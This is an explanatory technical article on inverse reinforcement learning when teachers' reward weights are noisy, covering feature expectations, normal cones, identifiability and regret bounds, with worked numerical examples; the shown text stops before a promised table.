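# Inverse reinforcement learning from feature expectations when the reward weights are noisy

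## Rewards as weighted features, and what noise in the weights means

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals by looking for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. A reward function gives a number to each thing the agent might do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives this function and searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, such as speed, safety and comfort in driving, so that only the weights are unknown.

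In practice nobody has the exact weights. A designer's estimate contains errors, and people who demonstrate a task each weigh its features a little differently. This noise raises three questions: whether an agent with slightly wrong weights still acts as it should, how much reward it loses when it does not, and how much a learner can infer from many people whose weights vary around a common standard.

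### Features, policies and their value

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which models a task as a sequence of choices. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and a probability distribution over starting states. The probability of reaching the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy, π, assigns to each state either a single action or a probability for each action. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value.

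A function φ maps each state s and action a to a list of d numbers, one per feature. The weights w are another list of d numbers, and the reward is the dot product w·φ(s, a), the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as their example. One feature might record whether the car has just hit another car and a second whether it is in the middle lane, and the weights determine how much each matters relative to the other. In one of their tests, an agent moves on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, and 64 features record which of 64 blocks it is in, so 64 weights determine the reward of all 16,384 cells.

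The linear form still allows complicated rewards, because the features themselves can be complicated. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers* (Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, 2021), which proved the central theorems about learning from teachers with noisy weights, notes that if a neural network computes the reward, φ can stand for all of the network except its last layer. Missing features are a more serious limitation. If part of the true reward lies outside the features, Abbeel and Ng's learner may fall short of its expert in proportion to the largest piece left out, and no correction of the weights would remove that shortfall.

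The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from following it. With a linear reward the weights are the same at every step and in every turn of chance, so they come out of both the sum and the expectation (E, the average over everything that may happen):

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t, a_t)] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under that policy. It depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward weights.

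An invented case with numbers shows how this works. A delivery robot makes two moves, with γ = 0.9, and there are two features, progress and keeping clear of pedestrians. Its first move, along an alley, has features (1, 0). Its second move crosses a square, where it always keeps clear of people but has only an 80% chance of getting through without a hold-up. The features of that move are therefore (1, 1) with probability 0.8 and (0, 1) with probability 0.2, or (0.8, 1) on average. Discounting the second move gives

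μ = (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.8, 1) = (1.72, 0.9)

If progress has weight 1 and keeping clear has weight 2, the route is worth 1.72 + 1.8 = 3.52. Adding up rewards move by move gives the same answer, with 1 for the alley and 0.9 × (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2) = 2.52 for the square. A second route stays in the alley for both moves and has feature expectations (1.9, 0), so it is worth 1.9. With weights (1, 0.1), the square route would be worth 1.81 and the alley route still 1.9, making the alley route the better one. The two vectors are enough to compare the routes under any weights without simulating the robot again.

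Suppose an agent chooses a policy at random before it starts, π₁ with probability λ and π₂ otherwise, and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng point out that the feature expectations of this mixed policy are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂), and that its value is the same weighted average of the two policies' values. With n teachers, the uniform mixture chooses one teacher's policy at random, each with probability 1/n, and follows it throughout.

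### Learning from behaviour without knowing the weights

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide learning from demonstrations into copying the behaviour directly and inferring the hidden objective behind it. They credit the name "inverse reinforcement learning" to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, stated the problem for Markov decision processes as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to use the solution to teach machines skills and to find out what natural systems are optimising, but many reward functions fit any one policy.

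Abbeel and Ng found a way to proceed without removing that obstacle. They report that engineers often adjust a reward function by hand until the behaviour looks right. Although they could drive competently themselves, they did not believe they could write down the weights for driving well. They assumed an expert who tries, perhaps imperfectly, to maximise a linear reward with unknown weights, and they sought only a policy that does about as well as the expert's under that reward.

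A learner can perform nearly as well as the expert if its feature expectations are close to the expert's. If the expert's vector is μ_E and the learner finds a policy π with ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where the bars denote Euclidean length, the difference in value under weights w is |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|. The size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the difference is at most ‖w‖ε, and at most ε if the weights have length 1 or less. For example, if the expert takes the robot's square route, with feature expectations (1.72, 0.9), and the learner's policy has (1.70, 0.93), the distance between them is √(0.02² + 0.03²), or about 0.036. For any weights of length at most 1, the learner's policy is therefore within about 0.036 of the expert's in value. This is why Abbeel and Ng could build their algorithm on feature matching without recovering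 the true weights.

### The noise model

The argument so far concerns one expert with one set of weights. Noothigattu and colleagues add a crowd and an error term. They posit true weights w*, which fix how much each feature is really worth, and give teacher i the noised weights

w_i = w* + η_i

where η_i is a random vector with one error for each feature. Each teacher then follows a policy that is optimal for w_i, and the learner sees a stretch of the resulting behaviour but never the weights.

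The same equation also describes a single agent with a single estimate. A designer or a learning algorithm arrives at w* + η, the agent optimises that vector as though it were correct, and the question is how badly it does under w*. This agent has the noisy weights themselves but no other draws to compare them with, whereas the learner in the crowd setting has many draws but sees only what each teacher did. The value of a uniform mixture is the average of the teachers' values, so if every error comes from the same distribution, the mixture's expected true reward equals that of an agent acting on one noisy estimate. Any bound on the expected loss of one therefore applies to the other.

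The noise law is the probability distribution of η. Noothigattu and colleagues assume throughout that different teachers' errors are independent draws from the same noise law. To bound the loss, they also require that the errors in different weights be independent and that very large errors be rare enough. For their impossibility result, the errors in different weights need only be independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Their method for recovering the best option assumes Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ, called the noise level, in every weight. Only the Gaussian condition guarantees that the errors average to zero across teachers. Under the weaker conditions, a whole population of teachers could overvalue the same feature, and their shared bias would still count as noise.

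A noise level is meaningful only relative to the size of the true weights, because multiplying w* and η by the same positive number doesn't change anyone's choice. For the theorems that measure loss, Noothigattu and colleagues therefore fix the scale by requiring w* to have length at most 1 and each feature to lie between −1 and 1.

Loss means regret, the true reward of the best policy minus the true reward of the policy actually followed. With π* for a policy that is optimal under w*,

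regret(π) = w*·μ(π*) − w*·μ(π)

Both terms of the regret use the true weights, so the noisy weights affect it only by determining which policy the agent follows. Suppose the delivery robot's true weights are (1, 2) and its estimate contains the error (0, −1.9), so that it works with (1, 0.1). It takes the alley route, which scores 0.09 higher under the estimated weights than the route that is best under the true weights. Its regret is 3.52 − 1.90 = 1.62.

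Two other kinds of error are easy to confuse with noise in the weights. One is noise in single actions: a demonstrator who knows perfectly well what matters takes a wrong turn now and then. Such slips come and go from step to step, while a teacher with noised weights is consistent, pursuing a slightly wrong goal and pursuing it optimally all the way through. Noothigattu and colleagues contrast their problem with earlier work by Zheng, Liu and Ni, in which a small fraction of the observations are anomalous and the rest are sound. Among teachers with noised weights, very few may be following a near-perfect policy. (An action that fails because the world is unpredictable belongs in neither group. In Abbeel and Ng's grid a move goes astray 30% of the time, and the transition probabilities already cover that.)

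The other is sampling error in the observed features. An observer estimates feature expectations by averaging over a finite number of runs, each cut off after a finite number of steps. Someone who watched the delivery robot five times and saw two hold-ups would estimate its chance of a clear crossing at 0.6 instead of 0.8, and its feature expectations at (1.54, 0.9) instead of (1.72, 0.9). More runs reduce this error. In Abbeel and Ng's guarantee, the number of demonstrations that suffices grows with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated shortfall, so halving ε quadruples that number. Watching one teacher for longer does not reduce the error in that teacher's weights, because every run follows from the same wrong goal.

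### Why anyone would assume like-minded teachers

The 2021 paper was motivated by an interest in aligning AI systems with human values. Inverse reinforcement learning had been one prominent proposal for matching a system to one person's values, and Noothigattu and colleagues wanted to extend it to the values of a society. Data on that scale exist, since Noothigattu, Procaccia and others had built a system in 2018 that decides ethical dilemmas using data from 1.3 million people. But if people's reward functions differ greatly, a policy that pools their behaviour may not be coherent, and there is no common standard for judging it. The assumption of a shared w* provides that standard. It also distinguishes the problem from earlier research on agents with several distinct intentions, where the main difficulty is sorting the observations into groups.

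Noothigattu and colleagues justify the assumption with an analogy that John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Noam Chomsky had argued that competent speakers share a set of grammatical principles, although their speech suffers from "memory limitations, distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and errors". Rawls made the corresponding claim about morality, that people have common moral rules in mind but their conduct only approximates them. In the model, w* represents the common rules and η represents how far conduct departs from them. Noothigattu and colleagues add that work in moral psychology has since supported the idea.

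The model fits less closely than the paper implies, because distraction and lapses of memory vary from moment to moment. They are closer to noise in single actions than to an error that lasts through a teacher's whole demonstration. The model better suits a person who holds the common principles but persistently gives one of them too much weight. Its "true" weights are the ones around which the teachers' weights scatter, so they don't have to represent a good standard. In the ethics statement of the paper's full version, Noothigattu and colleagues warn that learning from teachers may lead to undesirable behaviour if the teachers' values do not centre on a reasonable moral system.

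### Three options

A small example from the paper's experiments is enough to show most of what noise in the weights can do. There is one decision, with two features and three options:

- A = (1, 1)
- B = (2, −δ)
- C = (−δ, 2)

The true weights are (1, 1), and δ is a positive number, here 0.25. Because there is only one decision, each option is a policy and its features are its feature expectations. Option A is balanced. B offers twice as much of the first feature at a small cost in the second, and C does the reverse. The true rewards are 2 for A and 2 − δ = 1.75 for both B and C, so A is best and either alternative carries a regret of 0.25. (The numbers exceed the scale that the theorems use. Halving the features and dividing all weights and errors by √2 brings them within it, changes no choice, and divides every regret by about 2.83.)

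Three invented teachers, each with a different error, might choose as follows.

| Error η | Noised weights | Teacher's own value for A, B, C | Choice | True reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2) | (1.3, 1.2) | 2.5, 2.3, 2.075 | A | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2, 2.875, 0.625 | B | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| (−0.6, 0.1) | (0.4, 1.1) | 1.5, 0.525, 2.1 | C | 1.75 | 0.25 |

The first teacher has both weights wrong but has zero regret. The second believes B is better than A by 0.875, but B is actually worse by 0.25. A uniform mixture of the three teachers' choices has feature expectations of about (0.917, 0.917) and a true reward of about 1.83, for a regret of about 0.17. A learner who knew the teachers' weights could do better by averaging them, because the average is about (1.07, 0.93) and A is the best option under those weights. A learner who sees only the teachers' behaviour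 sees each option chosen once.

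## Why wrong weights can still give the right policy

In the three-option example, a teacher with weights (1.3, 1.2) makes the same choice as an agent with the true weights (1, 1). Whether an error in the weights changes the choice depends on the geometry of the feature expectations, which also limits what anyone can learn about the weights by watching behaviour.

### The polytope of feature expectations

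Each policy corresponds to a point, its vector of feature expectations. The shape that all these points form together follows from how an agent can divide its time. For each state s and action a, let x(s, a) be the share of the agent's discounted time that it spends taking action a in state s. An agent can only act in a state as often as it starts there or arrives there, which gives one linear equation per state:

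Σ_a x(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

Here p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of reaching s after taking action a′ in state s′. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) relies on Puterman's (1994) result that the non-negative solutions of these equations are exactly the divisions of time that some policy produces.

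The shares sum to 1 and satisfy finitely many linear equations and inequalities, so the set of possible shares is a convex polytope, which generalizes a convex polygon to any number of dimensions and has flat sides and finitely many corners. Feature expectations are a fixed linear function of the shares, μ(π) = Σ x(s, a) φ(s, a) / (1 − γ), so the set of possible feature expectations is also a convex polytope. Each corner of this second polytope is achieved by some policy that takes a single action in each state, and mixtures of these policies achieve all the other points.

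In the three-option example, the polytope is a triangle with corners A = (1, 1), B = (2, −0.25) and C = (−0.25, 2). The midpoint of the side from B to C is (0.875, 0.875), so A is only 0.125 beyond it in each feature. If δ were 0, A would lie on the line between B and C and would not be a corner.

### A cone of weights for each corner

An agent with weights w chooses the point of the polytope with the highest w·μ. Points of equal value lie on a flat surface perpendicular to w (a line in two dimensions), and the value rises as this surface moves in the direction of w. The best point is the last one the surface touches before it leaves the polytope. This is usually a single corner, but if the surface last touches a whole side, every policy on that side is optimal.

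Turning w slightly tilts the surface, but it will normally still leave the polytope at the same corner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, describe the rewards that make a given behaviour optimal as the normal cone at its point. For weights, the cone of a policy π* consists of every w that satisfies

w·(μ(π*) − μ(π′)) ≥ 0 for every other policy π′

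Multiplying w by a positive number preserves all these inequalities, so an estimate ten times too large gives the same policy. The sum of two vectors in the cone is also in the cone, so if π* is optimal for two teachers with different weights, it is also optimal for the average of their weights. The zero vector belongs to every cone because zero weights make all policies equally good.

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, give the corresponding condition for a smooth boundary. The best policy's feature expectations must lie on the boundary of the set, and w* must be normal (perpendicular) to the boundary there. A smooth boundary has only one normal direction at each point, so if it is curved, any change in the direction of the weights, however small, would move the optimum. Haug and colleagues assume smoothness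 only for their proofs. In a finite decision process, the set has corners instead, each with a range of normals, so a policy can remain optimal despite an error in the weights.

### Ng and Russell's conditions

Comparing a policy with every other policy is impossible even in small problems. Haug and colleagues use a 20 by 20 grid with four possible moves in their experiments. There are 4^400, or more than 10^240, policies that assign one move to each cell of this grid.

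Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* contains a much shorter test, for rewards R(s) that depend only on the state. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university lecture slides, derives it from Bellman's optimality condition: a policy is optimal from every state if and only if the agent can never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. The reward in the current state is the same whatever the agent does, so only the value of the next state matters. If a₁ denotes the policy's own action in each state, the condition is

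P_{a₁}V ≥ P_aV for every other action a

where V lists the policy's value from each state and P_a holds the transition probabilities under action a. Since V = (I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R, with I the identity matrix, the condition becomes

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹R ≥ 0

This is one linear inequality for each state and each alternative action, so the grid needs 1,200 of them.

Suppose a robot can be in a street or a depot and at each step can stay or switch, with discount factor γ = 0.9. Its policy is to go to the depot and stay there. Under this policy, the value of the depot is 10R_depot and the value of the street is R_street + 9R_depot. The policy is optimal if the depot's value is at least as high as the street's, which reduces to R_depot ≥ R_street. The reward pairs (R_street, R_depot) = (0, 1), (−5, −4) and (0, 100) all satisfy this condition. So do (0, 0) and (3, 3), under which every policy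 is optimal.

Any constant reward, including zero, passes the test for every policy in every environment. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and proposed choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from the others. Rewards would be unbounded under that choice alone, so lecture slides from Brown University (2024) list an upper limit on each state's reward, along with an optional penalty that favours sparse rewards. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which excludes the zero reward but still allows a constant one.

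### How large an error the policy can absorb

The margin is the smallest change in the weights that makes another policy as good as the present best one. Let μ* be the feature expectations of the best policy under the true weights, and μ′ those of any rival whose feature expectations differ. Then

margin = min over rivals of w*·(μ* − μ′) / ‖μ* − μ′‖

The numerator is the rival's regret. Dividing it by the distance between the two policies' feature expectations gives the distance from w* to the nearest weights under which the policies tie. The margin is therefore the distance from w* to the nearest wall of the best policy's cone.

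Any error shorter than the margin leaves the policy unchanged. If m is the margin and ‖η‖ < m, then for every rival

(w* + η)·(μ* − μ′) ≥ w*·(μ* − μ′) − ‖η‖‖μ* − μ′‖ ≥ (m − ‖η‖)‖μ* − μ′‖ > 0

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second uses the definition of the margin. The best policy still beats every rival, so the regret is zero. A guarantee based only on the error's length cannot cover longer errors, because an error of length m pointing directly toward the nearest boundary produces a tie, and a slightly longer one changes the policy.

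For the three-option example, A is at least as good as B when w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2w₁ − δw₂, and at least as good as C when w₁ + w₂ ≥ −δw₁ + 2w₂. Rearranging gives A's cone:

w₁/(1 + δ) ≤ w₂ ≤ (1 + δ)w₁

At δ = 0.25, the second weight must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the first. The difference between A and B is (−1, 1 + δ), and under the true weights (1, 1) it is worth δ. C gives the same figures by symmetry, so

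margin = δ / √(1 + (1 + δ)²)

The margin is 0.25/1.601 = 0.156 at δ = 0.25 and 1/√5 = 0.447 at δ = 1. As δ grows without limit, A's cone widens towards the whole region where both weights are positive, and the margin approaches 1.

A's cone is narrow because the triangle's angle at A is wide. In two dimensions, the angle of a corner and the angle of its cone add up to 180°. At δ = 0.25, the angle at A is about 167.3°, so its cone is only about 12.7° wide. The angles at B and C are about 6.3° each, so B and C are each optimal over a range of about 173.7°. Noothigattu and colleagues observe that A's cone becomes very narrow as δ approaches 0, although A remains the best option under the true weights.

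Suppose, still at δ = 0.25, that an agent estimates the weights as (3, 2.6). The error is (2, 1.6), which is about 2.56 long and more than 16 times the margin. But the second weight is 0.87 times the first, which is inside the cone, and the agent scores A at 5.6, B at 5.35 and C at 4.45. Most of this error lengthens the weight vector without changing its direction. An estimate of (1.13, 0.87) has an error only 0.18 long, but its second weight is 0.77 times the first, which is outside the cone. An agent with this estimate scores A at 2.00 and B at about 2.04, so it chooses B. An error longer than the margin may or may not change the policy, and the probability that it does depends on the noise distribution as well as on the cone.

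### When some features are missing

Haug and colleagues used their condition to study a learner who does not see all the features that determine the true reward. In their example, five cells in a row have weights −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. A learner who sees only the middle cell cannot distinguish this policy from its mirror image, which moves left and earns the same total with the opposite sign.

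Haug and colleagues scale w* to length 1 and define the teaching risk as the largest value of w*·v over all vectors v of length at most 1 that the learner cannot observe. If the learner matches the teacher perfectly in the features it can observe, their true rewards differ by at most the teaching risk times the distance between their full feature expectations. Haug and colleagues also prove that if the boundary is smooth and the teaching risk is above zero, the truly best policy is suboptimal under any reward the learner could construct.

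That second result does not carry over to corners. Suppose the learner sees only one combined feature, equal to the first feature plus 0.9 times the second. Every reward it can express is a multiple of (1, 0.9), so it cannot represent the true weights, and the teaching risk is about 0.05. But (1, 0.9) lies inside A's cone, so the learner chooses A whenever it gives the combined feature a positive weight. If it saw only the first feature, the teaching risk would be about 0.71, and it could express only multiples of (1, 0), none of which lie in the cone except zero. It would choose B with a positive weight and C with a negative one. A learner with missing features can therefore still find the best policy if some reward it can express lies inside that policy's cone.

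### What behaviour cannot reveal

A wide cone lets an agent tolerate larger errors in its weights, but an observer learns less about the weights from the agent's choices. An observer who sees a perfectly informed teacher choose A at δ = 0.25 learns only that the second weight is between 0.8 and 1.25 times the first, or that both are zero.

In tasks with several steps, potential shaping is another source of ambiguity. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run, each later state's number is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so only −Φ(s₀), from the starting state, remains. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that potential shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount,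 which leaves all comparisons between policies unchanged.

In the street-and-depot example, suppose the robot earns 1 for every step it begins in the depot and 0 for every step it begins in the street. Setting Φ to 5 for the depot and 0 for the street changes the reward to 4.5 for moving to the depot, 0.5 for staying there, −4 for leaving, and 0 for staying in the street. A robot that starts in the street, moves to the depot and stays there earns 9 under the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 9 under the new one. If it moves back and forth forever, it earns about 4.74 under either. Observing the robot's behaviour in this environment therefore cannot show which of the two rewards it is pursuing.

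According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the normal cone consists of potential shaping plus a cone that comes from the constraints that hold exactly at the observed behaviour. In a task without safety constraints, these correspond to the actions that the policy never takes. Any reward that makes the behaviour optimal can therefore be built from zero reward by applying potential shaping and lowering the reward of unused actions.

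When rewards depend on the next state, they can also change without affecting the robot's choices, as long as the average reward for each action in each state stays the same. For example, suppose the delivery robot crosses the square without delay with probability 0.8, for a reward of 3, and is held up with probability 0.2, for a reward of 2. The average reward is 2.8, and it would still be 2.8 if the rewards were 3.5 for a clear crossing and 0 for a hold-up. Skalse and colleagues call such changes S′-redistribution.

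A linear reward with few features removes much of this ambiguity, because most shaped rewards are not weighted sums of those features. In the three-option example, only zero weights give all three options equal value, so the remaining ambiguity is where the weights lie within the cone. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, however, every cell belongs to exactly one of 64 blocks, so the features always sum to 1. Adding the same number to all 64 weights therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount. That number can't be inferred from behaviour, but an error in it doesn't change which policy is best.

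Skalse and colleagues call a reward partially identifiable when several reward functions would still fit even unlimited data. They find that a policy that takes every optimal action determines the reward exactly, up to changes that leave the set of optimal policies the same. This rules out the zero reward in most cases, because every action is optimal under a zero reward and the teacher would take them all. The remaining ambiguity is therefore harmless to a learner that only needs an optimal policy for the same environment, although the inferred reward may fail in a new one.

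Imperfect behaviour can be more informative than perfect behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions exponentially more often, so its mistakes reveal how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose such an agent faces the three options at δ = 0.25, and the odds of choosing one option over another are e raised to the difference in their values. With weights (1, 1) it chooses A about 39% of the time and B and C about 30% each. The logarithms of the odds of A against B and of A against C are both 0.25, which gives two equations:

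−w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 0.25 and 1.25w₁ − w₂ = 0.25

Their only solution is (1, 1). Skalse and colleagues prove that, in general, a Boltzmann-rational policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. The result requires the agent to make mistakes in exactly the assumed way, and they acknowledge that people rarely do. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing such randomised behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to an additive constant.

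Teachers who disagree can all be optimal under the same weights only if those weights make their choices tie for best. In the three-option example, weights of (1.25, 1) make A and B tie for best, but if the teachers between them choose all three options, only zero weights fit. Kim and colleagues therefore widen each teacher's cone. They assume a known upper limit on how far each teacher falls short of the best policy, and keep only the rewards under which every teacher is within their limit. They prove that if the teachers vary enough, this can recover the rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no teacher comes close to that policy.

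If the weights in the three-option example are scaled to sum to 1, the true weights are (0.5, 0.5), and B and C are each worth 0.125 less than A. Suppose the teachers choose only B and C, and the learner is given 0.125 as the upper limit on each shortfall. Under weights (x, 1 − x), A is worth 1, B is worth 2.25x − 0.25 and C is worth 2 − 2.25x. B and C must each be worth at least 0.875, which requires x ≥ 0.5 for B and x ≤ 0.5 for C. Only the true weights meet both conditions, even though no teacher chose A. If the limit is 0.25 instead, x can lie anywhere from about 0.444 to 0.556, which is the range where A is optimal. A looser limit would admit weights that favour B or C, so the method depends on knowing fairly accurately how badly the teachers perform.

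## How much true reward a noisy estimate loses

If the error in the weights is larger than the margin, it can make the agent choose a different policy. The expected loss then depends on how much worse that policy is under the true weights and how likely the noise is to make the agent choose it.

### The regret inequality

Let π* be the best policy under the true weights w*, and let π_η be a policy that is optimal for the noised weights w* + η. The regret of π_η is w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π_η)). Writing w* as (w* + η) − η splits this into two parts:

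regret(π_η) = (w* + η)·(μ(π*) − μ(π_η)) + η·(μ(π_η) − μ(π*))

The first part is zero or negative, because π_η is at least as good as π* under the noised weights. Dropping it leaves

regret(π_η) ≤ η·(μ(π_η) − μ(π*))

The delivery robot's error of (0, −1.9) led it to take the alley, which has 0 of the second feature, instead of the square, which has 0.9. The right-hand side is −1.9 × (0 − 0.9) = 1.71, slightly more than the regret of 1.62. The difference of 0.09 is how much higher the alley scores than the square under the noisy weights, a term the derivation drops.

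Only errors in weights whose features change between the two policies contribute to this bound. A cruder bound needs no knowledge of which policy the agent ends up following. If every feature lies between −1 and 1, every feature expectation lies between −1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ), because 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Two policies can therefore differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in each of the d features, and the distance between their feature expectations is at most 2√d/(1 − γ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

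regret(π_η) ≤ 2√d‖η‖/(1 − γ)

The bound has a factor of 2 because the agent can undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one it follows, each by up to √d‖η‖/(1 − γ). *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same argument for rewards that need not be linear in a few features. It shows that the distance between two reward functions, in any norm, limits how much each policy's value can differ between them, and derives a regret bound from that limit.

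Multiplying the noisy weights by a positive number does not change the policy, so the inequality holds for every positive multiple, and the multiple closest to w* gives the tightest bound. In the three-option example, the estimate (3, 2.6) is far from the true weights (1, 1), but multiplying it by 0.355 gives about (1.07, 0.92), which is 0.10 away. This distance is less than the margin of 0.156, so the agent still chooses A.

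### Averaging over the noise

Noothigattu and colleagues turn the inequality into a statement about expected regret. They write that it was unclear in advance whether such a result would hold, since small changes in rewards might conceivably lead to very poor policies. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that the errors in different weights are independent and that each squared error is sub-exponential. A random variable X is sub-exponential with parameters (ν, b) if

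E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(ν²λ²/2) whenever |λ| < 1/b

which means roughly that large values become exponentially rare. Let u be the mean squared error per weight. The theorem states that the expected true reward of the uniform mixture falls short of the best policy's by at most a constant times

d√u + ν√(d/u) + b/√u

where the constant includes the factor 1/(1 − γ). For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, u is σ² and the squared errors are sub-exponential with parameters (2σ², 4σ²). The three terms become dσ, 2√d σ and 4σ, so the expected loss is of order dσ.

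The second and third terms come from the way the proof estimates the average length of η, by integrating a bound on the probability of large errors. A shorter argument, which does not appear in the paper, makes them unnecessary. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average. Since the average of ‖η‖² is du, the average of ‖η‖ is at most √(du), and

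expected regret ≤ 2√d × √(du)/(1 − γ) = 2d√u/(1 − γ)

The shorter argument requires only that u be finite. The errors may be correlated across weights, have a nonzero mean (u then includes the squared bias), and have heavy tails. For example, the argument covers errors that follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, because their variance is finite. Theorem 4.1 does not cover them, because the square of a variable with that distribution is not sub-exponential. For Gaussian noise, the new bound is 2dσ/(1 − γ). The exact expression in the paper's proof is about 3 times as large with 2 features, 1.5 times with 10, and 1.04 times with 1,000.

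Both steps appear in work on optimisation. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) bounds the regret of a decision based on estimated costs by 2B times the average length of the estimation error, where B is the greatest length of any feasible decision vector. Setting B to √d/(1 − γ) gives the bound above. *Regret Equals Covariance* (Aldridge, 2026) uses the Jensen step to obtain a bound that requires only a finite variance. However, "regret" in that paper is a related but different quantity, the gain from learning the true costs before deciding rather than committing to the decision that is best for the average costs.

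Because w* has length at most 1, no policy's regret can exceed 2√d/(1 − γ), whatever the noise. The bound of 2dσ/(1 − γ) is therefore informative only when σ is below 1/√d. With 100 features, the error in a typical weight must be less than 0.1.

### One safe action against many tempting ones

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example to show that the loss can grow in proportion to dσ. It has one state and 2^(d−1) + 1 actions. The true weights are (1, 0, …, 0), so only the first feature has any value. One safe action has features (dσ/2, 0, …, 0). Each of the other actions corresponds to a subset of the remaining d − 1 features, with a 1 for every feature in the subset and a 0 for every other, so these actions are worth nothing. The noise level σ is at most 2/d, which keeps the safe action's first feature at or below 1.

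A teacher with noisy weights assigns some value to worthless features, and the subset containing exactly the features with positive errors looks best. Noothigattu and colleagues reason that about half the errors will be around +σ, so this subset will seem worth about dσ/2 and will beat the safe action with a probability that does not shrink as d grows.

A direct calculation gives a smaller value for the subset. About half of the errors are positive, but a positive Gaussian error averages 0.80σ, not σ, so the best subset is worth about 0.40(d − 1)σ, less than the safe action's dσ/2. For small d, the best subset is still often worth more than the safe action by chance. With σ = 2/d, a normal approximation suggests that roughly a quarter of teachers choose a subset when d = 10 and about 4% when d = 100. When d = 1000 and σ = 0.002, the safe action is worth 1, while the best subset seems to be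 worth about 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.037. Fewer than one teacher in a million would choose a subset, so the example as stated does not establish the claim for large d.

Lowering the safe action's feature to dσ/3 fixes the example, and any fraction below 0.40 would work in place of one third. At d = 1000 and σ = 0.002, the safe action is then worth 0.667, and its value under the noised weights varies by only about 0.001. Under those weights the best subset still appears to be worth about 0.80, which exceeds the safe action's value by 3.5 standard deviations of the subset's apparent value. More than 99.9% of teachers therefore choose a worthless subset, and the expected regret is almost exactly dσ/3 = 0.667. The upper bound for this case is 2dσ = 4 (γ = 0 because there is only one decision), so the theorem's dependence on dσ is correct up to a constant factor.

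The error vector in this example has length only about 0.063, compared with 1 for the true weights. It causes such a large loss because there are 2^999 subsets, and for any pattern of errors, one of them benefits from every error. Having that many alternatives is less artificial than it may seem, since a task with 999 successive yes-or-no choices has at least as many policies.

### Little noise in a fixed problem

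The example above makes the safe action less valuable as σ falls, so that the noise can always overcome its advantage. In most tasks the alternatives do not change with the noise level, and the regret then approaches zero much faster than σ does.

Suppose the noise is Gaussian with the same standard deviation in every weight. The component of η in any one direction is then also Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the weights at which a given rival ties with the best policy are at distance m or more from w*, the probability that the rival overtakes it is at most Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With K rivals and a margin of m,

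chance of a changed policy ≤ K × Φ(−m/σ) ≤ (K/2) × exp(−m²/2σ²)

Halving σ quadruples the exponent. Expected regret is at most this probability times the largest regret of any rival, so it falls at least as fast. Because of the factor K, the bound gives no protection against 2^999 subsets.

In the three-option example with δ = 0.25, the margin is 0.156 for both B and C. At σ = 1, A scores below B with probability Φ(−0.156) = 43.8%, and below C with the same probability. A scores below both in 0.3% of cases, when both noised weights are negative and nearly equal. Adding the two probabilities counts these cases twice, so the chance of a wrong choice is 43.8 + 43.8 − 0.3 = 87.3%. The choice shares, the fractions of teachers for whom each option is optimal, are 12.7% for A and 43.6% each for B and C. Every wrong choice loses 0.25 of true reward, so the expected regret is 0.873 × 0.25 = 0.218.

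The same calculation at other noise levels gives the following figures. The last column is the linear bound, which is 2.26σ in this example because B and C are both 1.60 away from A and the average error length is at most √2 σ.

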